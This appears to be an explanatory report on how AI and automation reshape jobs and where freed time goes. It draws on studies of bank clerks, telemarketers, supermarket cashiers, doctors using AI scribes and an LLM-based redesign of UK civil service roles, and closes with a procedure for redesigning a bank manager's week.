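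The bank reorganised the upstairs department before the cameras were ready, so the researchers could separate the two effects. The reorganisation cut the staff needed for 65,000 problem cheques from 650 to 530, and the cameras cut it by another 60. Two-thirds of the gain came from a change the bank could have made years earlier. Managers said they had been too busy absorbing other banks, though the reorganisation may have seemed worth the trouble only once the cameras were on their way. A firm that introduces AI and redesigns jobs in the same month could easily credit the software with gains that came from the redesign.

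The new upstairs job was better paid, but fewer people could get it. Most clerks moved up a pay grade after 80 hours of training. The rise in pay from $10.64 to $13.50 overstates their gain, because only the later figure includes the fifth of staff in a higher classification. The bank also cut 180 jobs, almost all held by people with no college education, and began to favour college graduates when it hired. It made the cuts without layoffs because about 30 per cent of the department's staff had been leaving each year.

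This evidence comes from one bank in the 1990s, and its managers supplied the output figures. But the bank faced the same question that our relationship manager's bank faces with the credit memo, whether doing one task helps the same person do the next.

### When the machine takes the easy calls

*From Mundane to Creative* (Luo, Jia and colleagues) describes a more recent experiment with a telemarketing company that sold credit cards. Agents had spent most of their time on calls that nobody answered and on people who hung up. The company had a chatbot make the opening calls from a script and pass on only the people who showed interest. After that, almost all of an agent's calls were real conversations.

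*When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2025), a summary by Temple University's Translational Research Center, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 3,144 potential customers to teams with or without a chatbot. Agents who worked with the chatbot successfully answered 2.33 times as many questions outside its training, the study's measure of creativity, and sold nearly twice as many cards as agents without it.

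The sales figure is more convincing than the count of questions. The researchers assigned customers to teams at random before the chatbot screened them, so neither team started with keener customers. The count of questions partly reflects the screening, since interested customers stay on the line and ask more.

The most skilled agents gained the most. In interviews, they said they had more energy for difficult questions and had developed new scripts, and many wanted the chatbot to do more. Less skilled agents said they now faced one demanding customer after another. They felt nervous and demoralised, and many didn't want the chatbot to take on more. The groups differed because the dull calls the chatbot took over had also been the easy ones. With only 40 agents in the experiment and 28 interviews, the size of the gap is uncertain.

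A bank would see the same effect if AI answered its clients' simple questions. Suppose ten clients contact a manager in a day, six with questions that take 10 minutes each and four with problems that take 30, for an average of 18 minutes. If AI answers the six simple questions, the average rises to 30 minutes, and a bank that counts queries per hour would conclude that the manager had become 40 per cent slower.

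### Cashiers who stopped taking payment

Supermarket cashiers had the opposite experience. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports an experiment at four supermarkets in Singapore that had two kinds of checkout. At the ordinary ones, cashiers scanned and packed the shopping and took payment. At the new ones, cashiers only scanned and packed, and customers paid at a machine. For 38 days, the stores moved cashiers between the two, so the researchers could compare how each of 38 cashiers worked at both, using about 152,000 transactions.

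Cashiers scanned 10.9 per cent faster when they didn't have to take payment. At an ordinary checkout, they spent about 32 seconds scanning each customer's items and 8 seconds taking payment. At the new checkouts, they spent about 28 seconds scanning and none on payment. Nearly a third of the time saved came from faster scanning. This is good evidence that the focus mechanism increases speed, but it doesn't cover quality.

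The slowest cashiers gained the most, whereas in telemarketing the most skilled agents did, probably because the machines took over different kinds of task. The supermarket's machines took over handling cash, which is stressful and takes concentration, so cashiers were left with an easier task. The telemarketer's chatbot took over the easy task and left agents with the hard one. Employers can use this difference to predict who will need help after a redesign. If AI takes over the relationship manager's documents and email, the bank should expect the telemarketing pattern and plan extra coaching for its weaker managers.

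The gain in scanning speed appears only after the researchers limit the influence of extreme values and compare cashiers with themselves. The raw average speed was slightly lower at the new checkouts. Quicker shoppers may also have chosen the new checkouts, and the supermarket supplied no customer data to test this directly. The researchers found no sign of it in the size and value of purchases.

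Store managers already had a use for the freed time. They opened and closed checkouts according to the number of customers, and sent spare cashiers to pack at other counters or stack shelves. Cashiers spent about 103 minutes of a shift at a new checkout, compared with about 128 at an ordinary one, but served roughly the same number of customers in total.

Cashiers seem to have liked the change. *Redesigning Jobs by Automating Disfavored Tasks Benefits Workers* asked cashiers at a supermarket chain that was introducing the same kind of checkout to choose between hypothetical jobs. Their answers implied that they valued the new job as much as a pay rise of 1.5 to 7.3 per cent. Their heart rates, which don't rely on self-report, were also 3.5 per cent lower in the new job.

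Other shops automated more of the checkout and made the job worse. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024) examines stores where customers scan their own shopping. Customers with simple purchases used the machines, so cashiers at the ordinary checkouts had more strenuous transactions, as the telemarketing agents did. The cashiers who supervised the machines had to enforce the rules, which brought them into conflict with the customers they were supposed to help. They still dealt with customers all day, but mostly when something had gone wrong, as the bank's manager would if AI took over client email.

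### Where doctors' saved minutes went

Doctors provide the best recent evidence on what people do with time that AI frees, because hospital software records much of their work. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the notes, which the doctor then corrects.

The time AI scribes save depends heavily on where researchers measure it. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* used simulated consultations. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or neither. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* summarises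 another randomised trial.

| Setting | Change in time spent on notes |
|---|---|
| Simulated consultations | −69% |
| Five health systems | −10%, or 16 minutes per 8 hours of appointments |
| 238 physicians, Nabla | −9.5% |
| 238 physicians, Microsoft's DAX Copilot | No significant change |
| Multistate trial | −0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes |

One reason for the gap between the simulation and the clinics is that doctors often didn't use the scribes. In the trial with 238 physicians, the physicians used scribes in about 30 per cent of visits. Only about a third of the adopters in the five health systems used one for at least half their visits, and that group saved 27 minutes on notes instead of 16. Even in the simulation, consultations were not significantly shorter.

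Rotenstein and colleagues could see some of the places where the time went:

- **Other work on the computer.** Adopters spent 16 minutes less on notes but only 13 minutes less in the records system as a whole. The researchers suggest that some of the difference went to checking notes or answering patients' messages.
- **More appointments.** Adopters saw about half an extra patient a week, although none of the health systems required them to. This earned an extra $167 a month per clinician.
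- **Less work in the evening.** Time in the records system outside working hours fell by 3 minutes, which could be chance.

Suppose a doctor has three eight-hour clinic days a week. The scribe saves about 40 minutes of computer time a week. If appointments last 30 minutes, half an extra appointment takes 15 of those minutes. The other 25 could have gone to longer conversations, breaks or anything else the software doesn't record, but the researchers didn't measure how clinicians used that time. Most adopters had also volunteered, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

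*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed 263 clinicians in six health systems before and after they used a scribe for 30 days. They reported paying more attention to patients, and the share with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent. These are large changes, but a before-and-after survey can't separate the scribe's effect from enthusiasm for a new tool.

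In the trial with 238 physicians, those using either AI scribe reported less exhaustion and a lighter mental load than those without one, even when their scribe saved no significant time. Writing notes while listening to a patient is tiring, and a scribe may relieve that strain even if correcting its draft takes the doctor just as long. The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, which could have affected their answers, and the researchers want larger trials to confirm the result. If it holds, measuring only the time saved would miss some of AI's benefits.

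In The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, a commentary on the study of five health systems warns that hospitals "risk squandering the benefits" if they simply turn saved minutes into more visits, because lower staff turnover and fewer costly mistakes may be worth more. This is plausible, since replacing a doctor is expensive and the $167 a month from extra visits is not much. But the study didn't measure burnout and followed most adopters for only a few months, so it can't show which use of the time is worth more.

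### What a language model did with 10,000 civil service jobs

The largest redesign exercise so far was an analysis of job advertisements, and it changed nobody's job. Ledingham and colleagues used a language model to extract 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 UK Civil Service job advertisements published between 2018 and 2026. Eight models then scored each task from 0 to 1 by how much of it AI could do. The average score, weighted to match the current workforce, was 0.36.

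To check the scores, fifteen specialists scored 71 of the tasks by hand. Their average had a correlation of 0.89 with the average of the eight models, although individual specialists often disagreed with each other. Older versions of two of the models gave scores about 0.1 lower, so the figures will go out of date as AI improves.

While 65.3 per cent of the variation lay within roles, similar roles also differed widely from one another. 61 per cent of the variation between roles remained among those in the same department, profession and grade. Job advertisements for civil service economists had an average score of 0.39, compared with 0.53 for the American O*NET list for economists and 0.61 for an international list. An employer that relied on either list would expect AI to free far more of its economists' time than their actual duties suggest.

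Using the average and spread of each role's scores, the measures that Hampole and colleagues developed, the researchers sorted the workforce into four groups.

| Group | Average score | Spread between tasks | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | High | Low | 30,730 |
| Augmentation | High | High | 92,197 |
| Concentrated | Lower | High | 92,053 |
| Insulated | Lower | Low | 276,730 |

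The labels help decide where to look first. A role in the displacement group has few tasks that AI can't do, which leaves little to build a new job around, while a role in the augmentation group has plenty. But the group sizes don't show that 30,730 posts are at risk, because they depend almost entirely on the researchers' cut-offs, which put the top quarter of roles in the high groups and then split each part by quarters again.

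The researchers had a language model redesign 10,000 roles from the augmentation group, using each role's job description. The model removed tasks that it judged AI could do, added a replacement for each one, and proposed extra work if any time was left over. It changed at least one task in 96 per cent of roles but removed only 12 per cent of the original tasks. Two-thirds of the replacement tasks involved reviewing or checking AI output.

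The changes freed time in about half of the roles where the language model replaced a task, 2.7 hours a week on average. The model filled most of that time with routine reporting and monitoring, such as updating trackers, writing regular summaries and sampling cases for quality. AI could do more of this work (an average score of 0.55) than of the tasks the worker had kept (0.41), so the model had moved people into work they would be likely to lose next.

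In one variant, the researchers told the model that the extra work must be something AI couldn't already do well. The share of extra tasks involving direct contact with people, such as coaching and supporting court users, rose from about 23 to 44 per cent, but the redesigned jobs as a whole hardly changed.

| Share of working time | Before | Redesigned | Redesigned, variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 30.0% | 24.6% | 24.4% |
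| Assurance, mostly checking | 8.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Work with outside partners | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| Managing people | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The instruction made so little difference because it applied only to the extra work, which took up about 3 per cent of working time. Most of the change came from the replacement tasks, where the model could still assign people to check AI. An employer that wants jobs with more human contact would have to set that aim for the whole job, not only for the hours left over.

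The researchers also had the model redesign 80 whole teams on the assumption that each would lose one post. That assumption cut headcount by 6.4 per cent, but the number of distinct roles fell by 17.7 per cent because the model merged overlapping jobs. Junior posts fell by 13.6 per cent and senior posts rose by 1.5 per cent. The model never cut a post from a senior role, although 54 of the 80 teams had senior roles. A department that followed these proposals would lose many of the junior posts in which people learn to do senior work.

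These proposals are all simulated. No manager or civil servant reviewed them, and the researchers ran the model only once for each role or team. The team exercise also assumes that one person can take over another's work with no loss. Job advertisements tend to leave out dull administrative work, so the real jobs may include more work that AI could take over.

### Redesigning the manager's week

These cases suggest a procedure that our bank could follow before it commits the relationship manager's nine free hours to anything.

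It should start by logging time. Managers, analysts and credit officers would record how long each task takes, including evening work, for four weeks before they start using the AI and again once they are using it. Until then, the nine hours freed for each manager are only a forecast. If managers used the AI for 30 per cent of their documents and email, as the physicians did with their scribes, it would save 3.6 hours instead of 12. After 0.9 hours of checking, each manager would have 2.7 hours free instead of 9.

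The bank should then test the AI and the new job separately. With 40 managers, it could randomly form four groups of ten.

| Group | Extra profit per manager each week (invented) |
|---|---|
| No change | $0 |
| AI only | $100 |
| New job only | $200 |
| AI and new job | $450 |

With these results, the AI and the new job would together raise earnings by $150 more than the sum of their separate effects, which is a good reason to introduce both. If the last group earned only $300, the bank could decide on the AI and the new job separately. With groups of ten, only large differences would mean much, so a bank with several regions should pool their results. If it doesn't want to leave anyone out, it could switch the groups over one at a time in random order and compare those that have switched with those still waiting.

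The bank needs to decide how to use the freed time before it appears. It should ask the managers, as Cabot Bank asked its clerks, because the managers know which tasks depend on each other. It could then rank the uses to know which to drop if the log shows fewer than nine hours.

| Use, in order of priority | Hours a week | Weekly cost at $60 an hour | Sign that it is working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations where a client wants their own manager | 2.5 | $150 | More clients stay or borrow again |
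| Coaching analysts | 2 | $120 | Analysts' memos need fewer corrections |
| Visits to firms with thin records | 1.5 | $90 | Fewer of these loans default |
| Unscheduled time | 3 | $180 | Less evening work, and fewer managers leave |

The manager spends 120 hours a year on conversations in which it matters who attends, or 2.5 hours a week over 48 working weeks. If only 2.7 hours a week are free, the bank can fit in these conversations and almost nothing else on the list.

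Targets and pay have to change together, or managers will keep doing what the old targets reward. The bank could keep the target for memos at its old level, so that faster drafting doesn't just lead to more memos, and stop counting queries per hour once AI answers the easy ones. It could also follow Cabot Bank and move managers up a pay grade when they complete training for the broader job. Weaker managers will probably need more coaching, as the less skilled telemarketing agents did, and the bank should pay strong managers for the time they spend coaching.

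The last step is to measure again after six months, after a year, and whenever the bank switches to a much better AI model. The clinicians' 30-day survey came too soon to show whether the gains lasted. Defaults take even longer to appear, so at first the bank may have to judge the visits by whether they turned up anything that wasn't in the file. It should also log the time of the analysts and credit officers again, because saving managers time can create extra work for these staff.

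If a use isn't worth its cost after a year, the bank should try the next one on the list or let the number of managers fall. It could reduce the number without layoffs by not replacing people who leave, as Cabot Bank did. If four of the 40 managers leave each year, the bank would be down to 31 in a little over two years.
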